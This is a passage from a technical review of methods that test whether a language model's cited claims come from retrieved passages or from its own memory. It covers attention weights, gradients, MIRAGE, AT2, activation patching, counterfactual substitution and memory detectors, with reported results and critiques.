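Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected this second argument. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing the weights by hand for each text does not show that a trained model would ever produce them. They therefore trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention weights. They then tested each set of weights by using it to guide a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On film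 reviews, the original weights gave an F1 of 0.905, uniform weights 0.863 and the alternative weights 0.700, so the original weights carried information about which words mattered. But on one medical dataset, the alternative weights worked just as well as the originals.

The undisputed half of the argument matters more for provenance checks, because it shows that attention in these models was only weakly related to the effect of removing a word. The models were much smaller and simpler than today's transformers, but averaged attention was also unreliable in the *ContextCite* tests. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention to find which inputs mattered, when other methods, many of them using gradients, exist for that purpose.

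### Gradients and the effect of deletion

Each token enters the network as a vector called an embedding. Gradient attribution measures how the log-probability ℓ of the sentence responds to tiny changes in this vector. For token j with embedding eⱼ, the gradient is

gⱼ = ∂ℓ / ∂eⱼ

which is itself a vector, with one slope for each number in the embedding. Its norm condenses these slopes into a single score. *ContextCite* uses the L1 norm, the sum of their absolute values, while other methods use the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. A passage's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. One backward pass, which applies backpropagation through the whole network, gives the gradients for every token at once.

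The gradient norm has no sign, so a passage with a rival date can score as high as the passage that the model followed. A more basic problem is that a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and deleting a passage is a large change. Suppose only passage A gives the bridge's opening year, and we can fade it in from s = 0 (absent) to s = 1 (fully present). Let the logit of the sentence be −4 + 8s. With A fully present, the sentence has a probability of 0.982, and its log-probability is almost flat because it cannot rise much further. The slope there is 8 · (1 − 0.982), or about 0.14, but deleting A lowers the log-probability by 4.0, so the slope understates the effect of deletion by a factor of about 28.

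Using the slope of the logit instead would solve the problem in this case, but not when passage C repeats the date. If w_A and w_C measure how far A and C have been masked, the simplest smooth formula for the logit is 4 − 8 · w_A · w_C. When both passages are present, w_A and w_C are zero, so the slope with respect to each is also zero. The gradient therefore misses the repeated date, as leave-one-out does.

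Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017, averages the gradient along a path instead of taking it at one point. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline input e′, such as blank embeddings, to the real input e:

IGⱼ = (eⱼ − e′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ gⱼ(e′ + t(e − e′)) dt

The scores of all tokens add up to ℓ at the real input minus ℓ at the baseline, so A gets the full 4.0 in the example with one dated passage. When C repeats the date, the average slope of the logit gives A and C scores of 4 each and B a score of 0, the same as their Shapley values.

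In practice, a program computes the gradient at a few dozen points along the path, which takes about as much computation as a short series of ablations. The result depends on the choice of baseline, and the points between the baseline and the input do not correspond to any text. Training never included an embedding halfway between "1932" and a blank, so the model's response to one may not mean much.

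### MIRAGE: find the dependent words, then trace them

In *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) combine a simple ablation with gradients. Their method, MIRAGE, first searches for the words in an answer that depended on the passages, then attributes each of those words to a passage.

In the first step, MIRAGE runs the model over the finished answer twice, once with all the passages and once with none. At each token, it computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two predictions, which is large if the passages changed the model's prediction. It selects tokens whose divergence exceeds a threshold. One version sets the threshold using human-annotated examples. The other needs no annotations and uses the mean plus one standard deviation of the divergences in the answer.

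In the second step, MIRAGE finds the token that the model would have written at the same place without the passages. If the answer says "1932" and the model would otherwise have written "1930", MIRAGE takes the gradient of

p("1932") − p("1930")

with respect to each token of the passages, with the passages back in place. The L2 norm of this gradient shows which tokens affect the choice between the two years. MIRAGE keeps either the three highest-scoring tokens or the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them. A sentence receives all the citations of its selected tokens.

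Removing all the passages at once avoids leave-one-out's problem with repeated facts. "1932" will stand out in the first step even if both A and C give the date. The weakness of gradients also does less harm in the second step, because MIRAGE uses them only to rank tokens, and the ranking does not change if the slopes are all too small by the same factor.

The threshold used without annotations is less convincing because it is relative to the other tokens in the answer. When a model answers from memory, all the divergences may be tiny, but a few will usually exceed the mean by a standard deviation, and MIRAGE will search for documents to cite for those tokens. Requiring a minimum divergence would help. The formula in the second step also fails if the model would have written the same token without the passages, since the difference is then zero regardless of their content.

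Qi and colleagues first compared MIRAGE with human annotations of whether each document supported a short answer in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian or Telugu. With the threshold set using annotations and the top 5% of tokens, MIRAGE agreed with the annotators in 86.7% of cases on average, and without annotations in 83.4%. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters reached 84.2% when the team first translated everything into English, but only 68.0% on the original texts. MIRAGE does well here because it uses the multilingual model that wrote the answers. Because the annotators judged support, the agreement shows that the cited documents were plausible sources but is little evidence of whether they caused the answers.

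The second comparison was with self-citation, in which the model cites documents as it writes. Two 7-billion-parameter models answered open-ended questions from the forum "Explain Like I'm Five", with five retrieved documents for each question. The team removed the models' own citations and used MIRAGE to add new ones to the same answers. An entailment model then judged both sets of citations.

| Model | Citations from | Precision | Recall | F1 |
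|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | The model itself | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr | MIRAGE, top 5% | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| LLaMA 2 | The model itself | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA 2 | MIRAGE, top 5% | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

MIRAGE's advantage over the models' own citations is mostly in recall, and much of it probably comes from sentences that the models left uncited. Zephyr left 55% of its sentences without a citation and LLaMA 2 left 62%, and each of these counts as zero. The advantage would be smaller against a current model trained to cite. The citations that LLaMA 2 did write were correct more often than MIRAGE's.

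One disagreement shows how such evaluations can confuse support with dependence. Asked about library alarms, Zephyr wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms, and cited document 3. According to that document, the code can stop a siren after someone has set it off by accident. MIRAGE cited nothing, and Qi and colleagues count this as a success because document 3 does not support the sentence. But Zephyr may well have based the sentence on document 3 and got its meaning wrong, in which case MIRAGE missed the source. Deleting document 3 and scoring the sentence again would show whether the sentence depended on it.

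### AT2: learning which heads to trust

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry use attention weights without assuming that every head is equally informative. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head in layer 19 attended to the distances 27, 21 and 25 in the match report, the same numbers that appeared in the sentence being explained. Heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated words. In this example, a plain average over all heads gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

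Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient θ for each head and scores a source s by

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ · attentionₕ(s)

where h runs over all heads in all layers and attentionₕ(s) is the total weight that head h puts on the source, averaged over the tokens of the sentence. If all the coefficients are equal, the ranking is the same as for plain averaging, and training starts from that point.

AT2 learns its coefficients from ablations. For each of 2,000 examples, the team masked a random half of the tokens and recorded the logit of the original sentence. They did this 32 times per example, with a new random half each time. AT2 predicts the effect of each ablation by adding up the scores of the remaining sources. Training adjusts the coefficients to maximise the correlation between these predictions and the recorded logits. This takes about 64,000 forward passes, as many as ContextCite needs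 for 2,000 answers with 32 ablations each. After training, AT2 can score new sentences without ablations.

The team tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with four datasets of news summaries and questions. They measured its accuracy with the top-k drop and the LDS. AT2 consistently outperformed plain averaging and gradient norms. It performed about as well as a ContextCite surrogate fitted to many ablations, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging did poorly. AT2 takes less than half as long as one forward pass and an eighth as long as one backward pass, whereas ContextCite takes at least 32 forward passes.

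The coefficients also transferred well. Training on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as training on the task itself, and coefficients learned from single tokens worked for whole sentences. AT2 also did well with a reasoning model whose own intermediate reasoning was among the sources. But AT2 has to be trained again for each new model, because the important heads are in different places. They were mostly in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini but spread throughout the network in Llama-3.1-8B.

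In a further test on HotpotQA, the team kept only the highest-scoring passages and asked the model to answer again. The answers improved more with passages scored by AT2 than with passages scored by a surrogate fitted to 32 ablations.

The training objective is a drawback for provenance checks because correlation ignores scale. AT2 learns which sources matter more than others in the same context, but not how much any of them matters. If a model knows when the bridge opened and would write 1932 without any passages, ContextCite's weights should all be close to zero. AT2 may still score A well above B, because the heads it relies on presumably still attend to the date in A. One extra forward pass without the context would show whether the passages matter enough for the ranking to be meaningful. Like the other methods here, AT2 also ignores influence that passes through earlier sentences of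 the answer, which *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tries to capture.

### Which parts of a model produce a citation

AT2 and MIRAGE are methods for finding the sources of a sentence. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss study how a model produces the citation itself. They use activation patching to find the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that make the model add "[1]" after an answer.

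Each question appears in two runs. In one, the document contains the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." In the other, the document is a sentence of the same form about something else. After the answer, the model normally opens a citation in the first run and ends the sentence in the second. Van Dort and Heuss measure this choice by the difference D between the logits of the opening bracket and the full stop. They then copy one internal activation from one run into the other and see how far D moves. When they copy from the run with the relevant document into the run with the irrelevant one, the score is

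(D after patching − D irrelevant) / (D relevant − D irrelevant)

A score of 1 means this activation alone fully restores the citation, and a score of 0 means it has no effect. Copying in the opposite direction shows which activations the citation depends on.

No single component controlled citing. Damaging one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for a citation, but restoring a single head typically brought back only 10–30% of it. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that several conditions must hold at the same time before the model cites, which makes citing easy to disrupt and hard to induce.

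Copying the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question is identical in both runs. The activation apparently encodes that the same name occurred in the document. The activation at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive, although one would expect it to matter a great deal if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss therefore suggest that citing runs in parallel with answering and relies on shallow cues such as matching names.

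To check that they had found the right components, the researchers made the components' outputs stronger or weaker. Multiplying the outputs by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Multiplying the outputs of a different selection of components by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. On HotpotQA, where the model has to cite exactly the right set of documents, adjusting the same components raised the share of fully correct citations only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

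These interventions are good evidence that the components influence citing. The evidence for a shallow cue is weaker, because only one document in each pair mentions the subject of the question. The model could tell them apart by matching names alone, but a model that also checked the content would show the same effect. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would separate the two explanations, since citing it for "Kampala" would show that the cue is shallow. The experiment with planted phrases in Command R+ comes closer to this test, and there the model cited documents that merely contained the right words.

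The claim that citing and answering run in parallel is also stronger than the data support. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they cannot say how much the two processes overlap, which they list as a limitation. They also report a cluster of effects at the last tokens of the answer, where late layers seem to assemble the decision. This is somewhat at odds with the claim that the answer's activation matters little. The study covers one model and citations to a single document, and does not examine how a model would choose between "quoted" and "condensed".

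### Detecting bad citations from internal signals

Internal signals might also reveal a bad citation as the model writes it. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) tested this on long reports that Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters wrote from up to 15 documents. It measured four quantities at each citation number: how closely the model's state matched the document text it attended to, how much attention went to the first token of the input, how large the feed-forward network's update was, and whether that update pointed in the same direction as the update from attention. A simple classifier used these measurements to predict whether the cited document supported the statement. A larger Llama model supplied the reference labels.

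The best classifier for the 8-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.670 for perplexity, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty. The classifier detected 69% of the bad citations, but two thirds of its warnings were false alarms. Dassen and colleagues compared it only with other methods based on internal signals. An ordinary entailment check would be a natural comparison and might well do better, since the labels came from a model that read the documents and the statements.

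Dassen and colleagues' most useful result is that feed-forward updates were larger at correct citations than at incorrect ones, in both models. Earlier work had treated strong feed-forward activity as a sign that a model was ignoring its documents, because feed-forward networks store many facts. Dassen and colleagues interpret their result as memory confirming what the documents say. That is possible, but feed-forward networks do more than recall facts, and the team measured the update at the citation number, after the model had written the statement. The size of the update therefore seems a poor basis for deciding whether a fact came from memory.

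### Who can run these methods

The methods differ in the access they need as well as in how much they compute. The table includes ContextCite for comparison.

| Method | Access needed | Extra computation for a new sentence |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Probability of a given text | 32 or more forward passes |
| Attention averaging | Attention weights | Very little |
| Gradient norm | Gradients, and so the model's weights | One backward pass |
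| MIRAGE | Full predictions and gradients | Two forward passes, and one backward pass per selected token |
| AT2 | Attention weights, and masking during training | Less than half a forward pass |
| Activation patching | Reading and overwriting internal activations | One forward pass per activation tested |

A company that runs a closed model has the model's weights and can use any of these methods. It may have to adapt its software because fast implementations of attention do not store the attention weights, but AT2 can recompute them from other internal values. The company's customers receive only text and sometimes the probabilities of a few likely tokens, so they cannot compute gradients, read attention weights or overwrite activations.

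Outsiders could run an open model on a closed model's answer and analyse the open model instead. Qi and colleagues decided against doing this with an existing set of annotated answers from PaLM, a closed Google model. They argue that another model would not naturally have written the same answers, so its internal signals might not explain them. They applied the same standard to the open model they did use, keeping only the 1,144 of 4,720 annotated test examples in which it reproduced the annotated answer from the same documents.

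A provider could instead compute the scores itself and send them with each answer. Customers would have to trust the provider's calculation, but they could spot-check it by deleting the highest-scoring passage and asking the question again.

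## Editing a passage to tell source from memory

Counterfactual substitution requires only that an experimenter can edit the passages sent to a model and read its replies. If the experimenter changes the bridge's date from 1932 to 1951 in passages A and C, an answer of 1951 suggests that the model used the passages, while 1932 suggests that it used parametric memory. The test is inconclusive if the model gives another year or declines to answer.

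Ablation only takes evidence away. Substitution adds a rival answer, so the model has to choose between the context and its memory.

### From swapped names to coherent edits

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, used substitution to study which source wins when memory and context disagree. They took questions whose answers were people, places, organisations, dates or numbers, and replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another entity. They kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. Their measure, the memorisation ratio, is

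M = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

so replies that match neither value drop out.

The team mainly tested versions of T5, a Google language model, that it had fine-tuned to answer questions from a passage. On questions from the fine-tuning set, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. Much of this memory apparently came from fine-tuning. In one comparison, the ratio was 29.5% on the fine-tuning questions and 1.5% on similar questions whose answers were not in the fine-tuning data. The team easily reduced the 29.5% to 2.6% by adding edited examples to that data. How often a model follows its passages therefore depends heavily on its training, and the rate for one model does not reliably predict the rate for another.

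*DisentQA* (2022) used edited passages to train a model to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory. In one example, the edit replaces Michelangelo with John Locke, and the model gives Locke as the passage's answer and Michelangelo as the answer from memory. But the edited passage still describes its subject as the sculptor of the Pietà, so anyone who knows a little art history would notice that something is wrong.

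Such leftovers may explain much of the resistance that early studies found. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT an edited passage that said "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and it still named Washington, D.C. as the capital. They then had ChatGPT write new, coherent passages supporting false answers. Models given two of these passages and no others seldom kept the answer they had given from memory. On one dataset, the memorisation ratio was 4% for ChatGPT, 9% for GPT-4 and 16% for Google's PaLM 2. A model that repeats the true value after a crude edit may therefore have read the passage and rejected it rather than ignored it.

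Xie and colleagues also show why an edit has to change every copy of the fact. When one passage agreed with the model's memory and another contradicted it, GPT-4's ratio rose to 65%.

*MemoReason* (2026) argues that regenerating a passage can change its sentence structure, the position of the evidence and the reasoning required, so a model's answer may change for reasons other than the altered fact. Editing the passage in place avoids this but leaves clues to the original fact. Dates and numbers are a reasonable compromise because changing one usually disturbs little of the surrounding text. Even so, if the passage about the bridge mentions its fiftieth anniversary in 1982, a model could work out the original year from the edited passage.

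### How often a cited fact comes from memory

Abbas and colleagues applied substitution to answers with citations. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. A program finds a number, typically a year, that occurs in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
3. The program replaces the number throughout the passages, titles included, with a false one. By default it moves a year by 18 to 40 years.
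4. The model answers again. If it reports the false value, the program labels the claim contextual. If it reports the original value, the label is parametric. If it reports neither, the program discards the case.

The main test used 800 questions from ASQA, a dataset of factual questions that need fairly long answers. The models were five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. About 70% of the answers contained a number the program could edit, and it discarded 19–24% of those cases as undecided.

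| Model | Decided claims | From memory | Memory claims with a citation | Context claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 6 (1.2%) | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 27 (6.5%) | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 38 (8.3%) | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 35 (8.2%) | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 56 (13.3%) | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 70 (15.7%) | 94% | 98% |

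Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often, although the confidence intervals for the three largest overlap. Model family mattered at least as much as size, since Llama's rate was nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

The last two columns matter most to a reader of provenance labels. From 3 billion parameters upward, claims from memory carried citations about as often as claims from the passages, so whether a claim has a citation is almost no clue to its origin. In one example, the passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but Qwen2.5-7B wrote that it began in 1037 and cited two of those passages.

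Two smaller tests with Qwen2.5-7B gave 4 memory claims out of 89 on ELI5, whose questions call for explanations, and 3 out of 124 on QAMPARI, whose answers are lists. These counts are too small to compare with ASQA. Only about a fifth of the answers had a number to edit, so substitution can test only a small part of such text.

### How the editing affects the rate

In an earlier version of the experiment, the program edited the text of each passage but not its title. A passage called "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029, and if a model took 2016 from the title, the program would label the answer parametric, meaning that it came from memory. The team discovered this when people labelled 97 cases without seeing the program's labels. They disagreed with the program on 18, and unedited titles explained 15 of those. The true value was still visible in a title or in the question in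 31–95% of the cases that the program had labelled parametric, depending on the condition.

After the program was changed to edit titles and skip values that occurred in the question, the rate fell from 12.4% to 6.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. On QAMPARI it fell from 16.2% to 2.4%. Any study that swaps facts in retrieved text could have the same problem. Less obvious leaks, such as the bridge's anniversary, could remain even after this correction.

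Abbas and colleagues contrast their rates with the 12–57% from the Command R+ experiment, which planted phrases in documents. They rightly note that the two experiments differ, because the Command R+ experiment tests whether a model will cite a document that merely contains the right words, while theirs tests which value a model reports. They also point out that their uncorrected rates were between 12% and 22%. This similarity does not help explain the Command R+ figures, since that experiment did not replace any values.

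The size of the edit has a large effect:

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years (default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

When an edit moves an event by two centuries, it is reasonable for a model to keep the original date, and this need not mean that the passage had no effect. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this, suggesting that their rate partly measures "resistance to contradicting evidence". They consider that the smallest edits come closest to measuring origin. But small edits could err in the other direction, because a model that has only loosely memorized a date as the early 1930s may readily adopt 1934.

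In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) edited documents for 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. In one case, GPT-4o had answered from memory that a congressman became a committee chairman in 1975. It changed its answer to 1965 when the document gave that year, but kept 1975 when the document gave 1899. Across the dataset, models followed a document less often when its value was further from their own answer and when they had been more confident without the document. Each rise of ten percentage points in that confidence lowered the rate at which they followed the document by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject. The rate from a substitution test therefore depends on both the strength of the model's memory and the implausibility of the edit.

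For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate also rose with the number of worked examples in the prompt, from 5.4% with none to 8.2% with two and 12.6% with four. Abbas and colleagues suggest that examples teach the model to cite, so it makes more cited claims that could be wrong. That would raise the number of wrong claims but not obviously their share, which is what they measured. Retrieving more passages made no significant difference.

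*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) uses a variant with two copies of a passage, each containing a different invented value, and the model answers the same question about both. A model might match one invented value by chance, but it is very unlikely to match both. In that study, a program converts each copy into a small set of extra weights for the model, but the same method would work with passages in a prompt.

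### Answers that give both values

Some replies give the passage's answer but also dispute it. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* was broadcast, Qwen2.5-14B gave the planted year, 2029, and added that the date looked like an error in its sources. Abbas and colleagues count a reply as flagging the conflict if it contains both the planted and the true value and objects to the source. Qwen2.5-14B flagged the conflict in 140 records, a quarter of its total, while the other five models combined did so in six.

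The study counts these replies as contextual because they assert the planted value. Leaving them out would raise the rate for Qwen2.5-14B from 13.3% to 20.0%. Counting them as parametric, on the grounds that the model plainly had the true date in memory, would raise it to 47%. None of these figures is simply correct, because the replies draw on both sources and the label allows only one.

Human readers found these cases difficult too. Three annotators judged 120 items from Qwen2.5-14B without seeing the program's label. They agreed with the program on 77–82% of items and with one another on 75–81%. The majority verdict matched the program's label in 82.8% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance between two sets of labels) of 0.66. In 18 of the 20 cases where they differed, the majority verdict was memory and the program's label was context. Of those 18 replies, 15 followed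 the passage while objecting to it.

More capable models will probably detect edits more often. Qwen2.5-14B still flagged 43 cases where the edit changed the year by only two to five years. If a model detects most of the edits, its replies may show how it handles suspicious documents more than how it answers from ordinary ones.

### Looking for memory without editing anything

Substitution requires a second answer for every claim and works only on facts that a program can swap. A detector based on the model's probabilities would use less computation and cover more of the text. Abbas and colleagues used their labels to grade ten such methods on the same claims. They reimplemented most of the methods, so the results apply to the quantity each method measures and not necessarily to the published system.

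The most successful methods compare the model's predictions with and without the passages at one token, the one that carries the disputed value. The team's own detector uses entropy, which measures how widely a prediction is spread:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Suppose a model chooses among ten possible years for the bridge. If it gives each year a probability of 0.1 without the passages, the entropy is 2.30. If the passages raise the probability of 1932 to 0.98, with the rest spread evenly, the entropy falls to 0.14. A model that has memorized the date might already give 1932 a probability of 0.9 without the passages, for an entropy of 0.54. The passages then lower the entropy by only 0.40, compared with 2.16 in the first case, so a small change suggests memory. Measuring the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the passages at the same token works equally well.

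Other methods make the comparison over a whole sentence. Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *ConSens*, compute the perplexity of the answer with an empty context, P_E, and with the passages, P_C. Here perplexity is the average of 1/p over the answer's words, leaving out function words and words from the question. The score simplifies to

ConSens = (P_E − P_C) / (P_E + P_C)

and lies between −1 and 1. In their example, the answer describes David Baker as a biochemist and computational biologist. A passage about his work on protein design lowers the average from about 3,978 to 186, for a score of 0.91. A passage about a footballer of the same name gives −0.94. Because the average is over 1/p, one very improbable word can dominate it, which may be why ConSens did slightly better than ordinary sentence likelihood.

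ConSens had AUROCs of 0.88–0.93 in Vankov and colleagues' own experiments, but those tests were easier. In one, ChatGPT wrote one answer with a passage and another without it, so the two could differ in content. In the others, the team removed the crucial sentences or a whole document and checked whether the score fell. The team scored ChatGPT's and GPT-4o's answers with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, so the scores can show whether a passage makes an answer more predictable to Llama, but not what ChatGPT or GPT-4o already knew.

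TrustMargin was the least successful of the ten, mainly because it has a different purpose. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMargin*, start with two answers from the same model, m from memory alone and r with retrieved passages, and decide which to keep. With ℓ as the average log-probability per token, they compute

prior margin = ℓ(r | question) − ℓ(m | question)

binding margin = [ℓ(r | question, passages) − ℓ(r | passages)] − [ℓ(m | question, passages) − ℓ(m | passages)]

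The prior margin is strongly negative if r is much less likely than m from the model's memory alone. The binding margin is large if r fits the question and passages together better than m does, after discounting words that are probable from the passages alone. The program keeps r if the prior margin plus half the binding margin exceeds −1.5. For Llama-3.1-8B, this rule raised the average F1 on two datasets to 42.6, from 37.3 with memory alone and 36.3 with retrieval. The method cannot reveal where r came from if m and r are identical, which is when a provenance label is hardest to check, because both margins are then zero regardless of r's origin.

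The table gives the mean and range of AUROC over the six models. The passage-level methods remove passages or keep them in isolation, as described earlier.

| Method | What it compares | Mean AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Disputed token, with and without context | 0.79 | 0.67–0.90 |
| Change in entropy | Disputed token, with and without context | 0.79 | 0.70–0.88 |
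| ConSens | Sentence, with and without context | 0.70 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Change in likelihood | Sentence, with and without context | 0.67 | 0.60–0.73 |
| Sufficiency | Passages | 0.67 | 0.60–0.81 |
| Leave-one-out, sum | Passages | 0.62 | 0.55–0.68 |
| Leave-one-out, maximum | Passages | 0.61 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Necessity | Passages | 0.59 | 0.52–0.69 |
| Entailment | Claim and passage | 0.51 | 0.45–0.55 |
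| TrustMargin | Two candidate answers | 0.46 | 0.38–0.53 |

The smallest model contributes only six memory claims, so its scores are unstable. Without it, the two token-level methods average 0.77 and still lead. Averaging over a whole sentence dilutes the signal, because only one of perhaps a dozen tokens carries the year. The entropy detector beat sentence likelihood by a statistically significant margin on three of the six models.

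In practice, the detector has to choose which token to examine. When it scored every number in an answer from Qwen2.5-7B and used the most suspicious one, its AUROC was 0.67, down from 0.76 when it was given the token. The answers had 3.8 candidate numbers on average, and the detector ranked the right one first about half the time.

### Why deleting passages reveals little about origin

The team also ran the published version of ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B. With 64 ablations per claim, its AUROC was 0.507, no better than chance.

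Abbas and colleagues explain that deleting a passage is a weak test of a claim's source because it removes support for every candidate value at once and doesn't force the model to choose between two of them. If the value also appears in another passage or in the model's memory, the probability the model gives it hardly changes, even if the claim came from the deleted passage.

This seems right for single passages, but it is not an argument against deletion in general, since the two best methods in the table also delete text. They remove all the passages together, so the model can't use another copy, and they examine the one token that matters. ContextCite's result reflects its purpose as much as its accuracy, because it was designed to rank the passages within a context, not to separate the context from memory.

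### Knowing a fact and using it

With the passages in the prompt, the probability and entropy of the disputed token were not useful for telling whether a claim came from the passage or from memory. On five of the six models, the confidence intervals for their AUROCs included 0.5. Without the passages, the AUROCs were 0.61–0.83. Abbas and colleagues explain that when a supporting passage is present, the model is confident of the value whether the claim is remembered or drawn from the passage, so the two kinds of claim look alike.

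The useful signal is therefore whether the model could have produced the value by itself. To see how far this goes, the team asked Qwen2.5-7B the same questions without any passages:

| Could the model give the value unaided? | Claims | From memory | From the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 220 | 29 (13%) | 191 |
| No | 205 | 6 (3%) | 199 |

The model is more than four times as likely to answer from memory when the fact is known, but even then it usually follows the edited passage. A detector that flagged every known fact would catch 29 of the 35 claims made from memory and raise 191 false alarms.

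The entropy detector's AUROC was 0.651 within the 220 known facts, compared with 0.776 over all claims, so much of its success comes from separating known facts from unknown ones. Among the unknown facts it reached 0.812, but that figure is based on six memory claims. Those six are odd because the model repeated a value that the passages no longer contained and that it could not recall when asked directly. The passages may have helped the model recall the value, or the edit may have left a clue to it.

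A deeper difficulty is that the meaning of "used" is unclear when the sources agree. If the model's memory and passage A both give 1932, either would have been enough to produce the answer, just as either A or C was enough in the earlier ablation example. Substituting a different date in A shows which source the model follows when they disagree, but the original answer may have come from the other one. A model might have relied on A while it agreed with memory, and rejected it only when the edited date conflicted. The answer would then be labeled parametric, even though the model had used the passage. Conversely, a model that had answered from memory might follow the document once the two conflicted, and the label would be contextual.

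### When a warning is worth giving

Suppose that a system attaches a warning to claims that probably came from memory. A false warning sends the reader to check a sound citation, and we can set its cost at 1. A miss leaves a misleading citation in place, at a cost of c. If the system flags a share b of all claims and a fraction P of its flags are correct, the correct flags save c · P · b and the false ones cost (1 − P) · b. The net gain is

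c · P · b − (1 − P) · b = b · [P · (1 + c) − 1]

which is positive only if

P > 1 / (1 + c)

With equal costs, precision must exceed 0.5. If a miss is three times as bad as a false warning, 0.25 is enough.

The highest precision that Abbas and colleagues reached was 0.45, for Qwen2.5-14B, and they conclude that the detector is not accurate enough to act on. When memory claims are rare, precision can be low even if the AUROC is respectable. For example, a detector that catches 60% of memory claims and wrongly flags 20% of the others has a precision of 0.21 if 8% of claims come from memory, and 0.43 if 20% do. Qwen2.5-14B did best mainly because one in five of its claims in this test came from memory, which matches the 20.0% rate calculated without the replies that flagged a conflict.

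The conclusion depends on how much worse a miss is than a false warning. A precision of 0.45 is worthwhile once a miss is more than 1.22 times as bad, as it easily could be in medicine or law. At a ratio of three to one, flagging reduced the total harm from errors by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, by 7% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, by 3% for Llama and not at all for the other three. At five to one, the best policy for Qwen2.5-14B flagged 35% of claims and reduced the harm by 46%. Flagging every claim would already reduce it by 20% at that ratio, so the detector accounts for only about 26 points of the reduction.

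A detector of this quality also cannot replace substitution for measuring how common memory claims are. The team's estimate of the rate from the detector's scores alone was far too high. With 150 labelled examples, the error was still 4.2 percentage points, about half the typical rate.

### The entailment result and its explanation

Abbas and colleagues say the chance-level entailment result has a structural cause. In their account, a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written, so the citation passes a support check. They repeated the test with three more entailment models and took the AUROCs of 0.42–0.65 across all four as confirmation.

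The argument is sound for ordinary passages but doesn't fit this experiment, because after the edit no passage agrees with an answer from memory. When the team restricted the check to cited passages for Qwen2.5-7B, the passage contained the claimed value for none of the 35 memory claims and 96.5% of the context claims. An entailment model should have rejected all 35 memory claims, but it gave them a higher average entailment score than the context claims (0.329 against 0.214). A program that only searched the cited passage for the number would have had an AUROC of about 0.98.

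More likely, the entailment models overlooked the contradiction. Their average score for context claims was low, although nearly all of those claims cited a passage with the right value. This suggests that the models handled these texts poorly in general. All four were fairly small and similar in design, so they could easily share a weakness with numbers.

Larger models do much better on a related task. Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, replaced numbers in true claims with random ones of the same length and asked large language models to check the claims against unchanged evidence. Without examples in the prompt, the models in the main comparison rejected 79–97% of the altered claims. They also wrongly rejected 13–28% of the true claims and accepted most claims in which symbols hid the digits. Still, they would probably have caught many of the contradictions that the smaller models missed.

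Even a better verifier could not tell source from memory in normal use, because an unedited passage A supports a date equally well whether the model recalled it or read it there. This is the main argument against using support checks to test origin, and the chance-level AUROC adds little to it. A direct test would score the original answers against the original passages, using the labels from the edited run.

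### Beyond numbers and small models

The study covers only numeric facts, and results for names may differ. When Longpre and colleagues replaced answers with ones of the wrong type, such as a date with a place, their models gave the original answer far more often if it was a date or a number than if it was a name. If the same holds for plausible edits, the rates for numbers overstate how often names come from memory.

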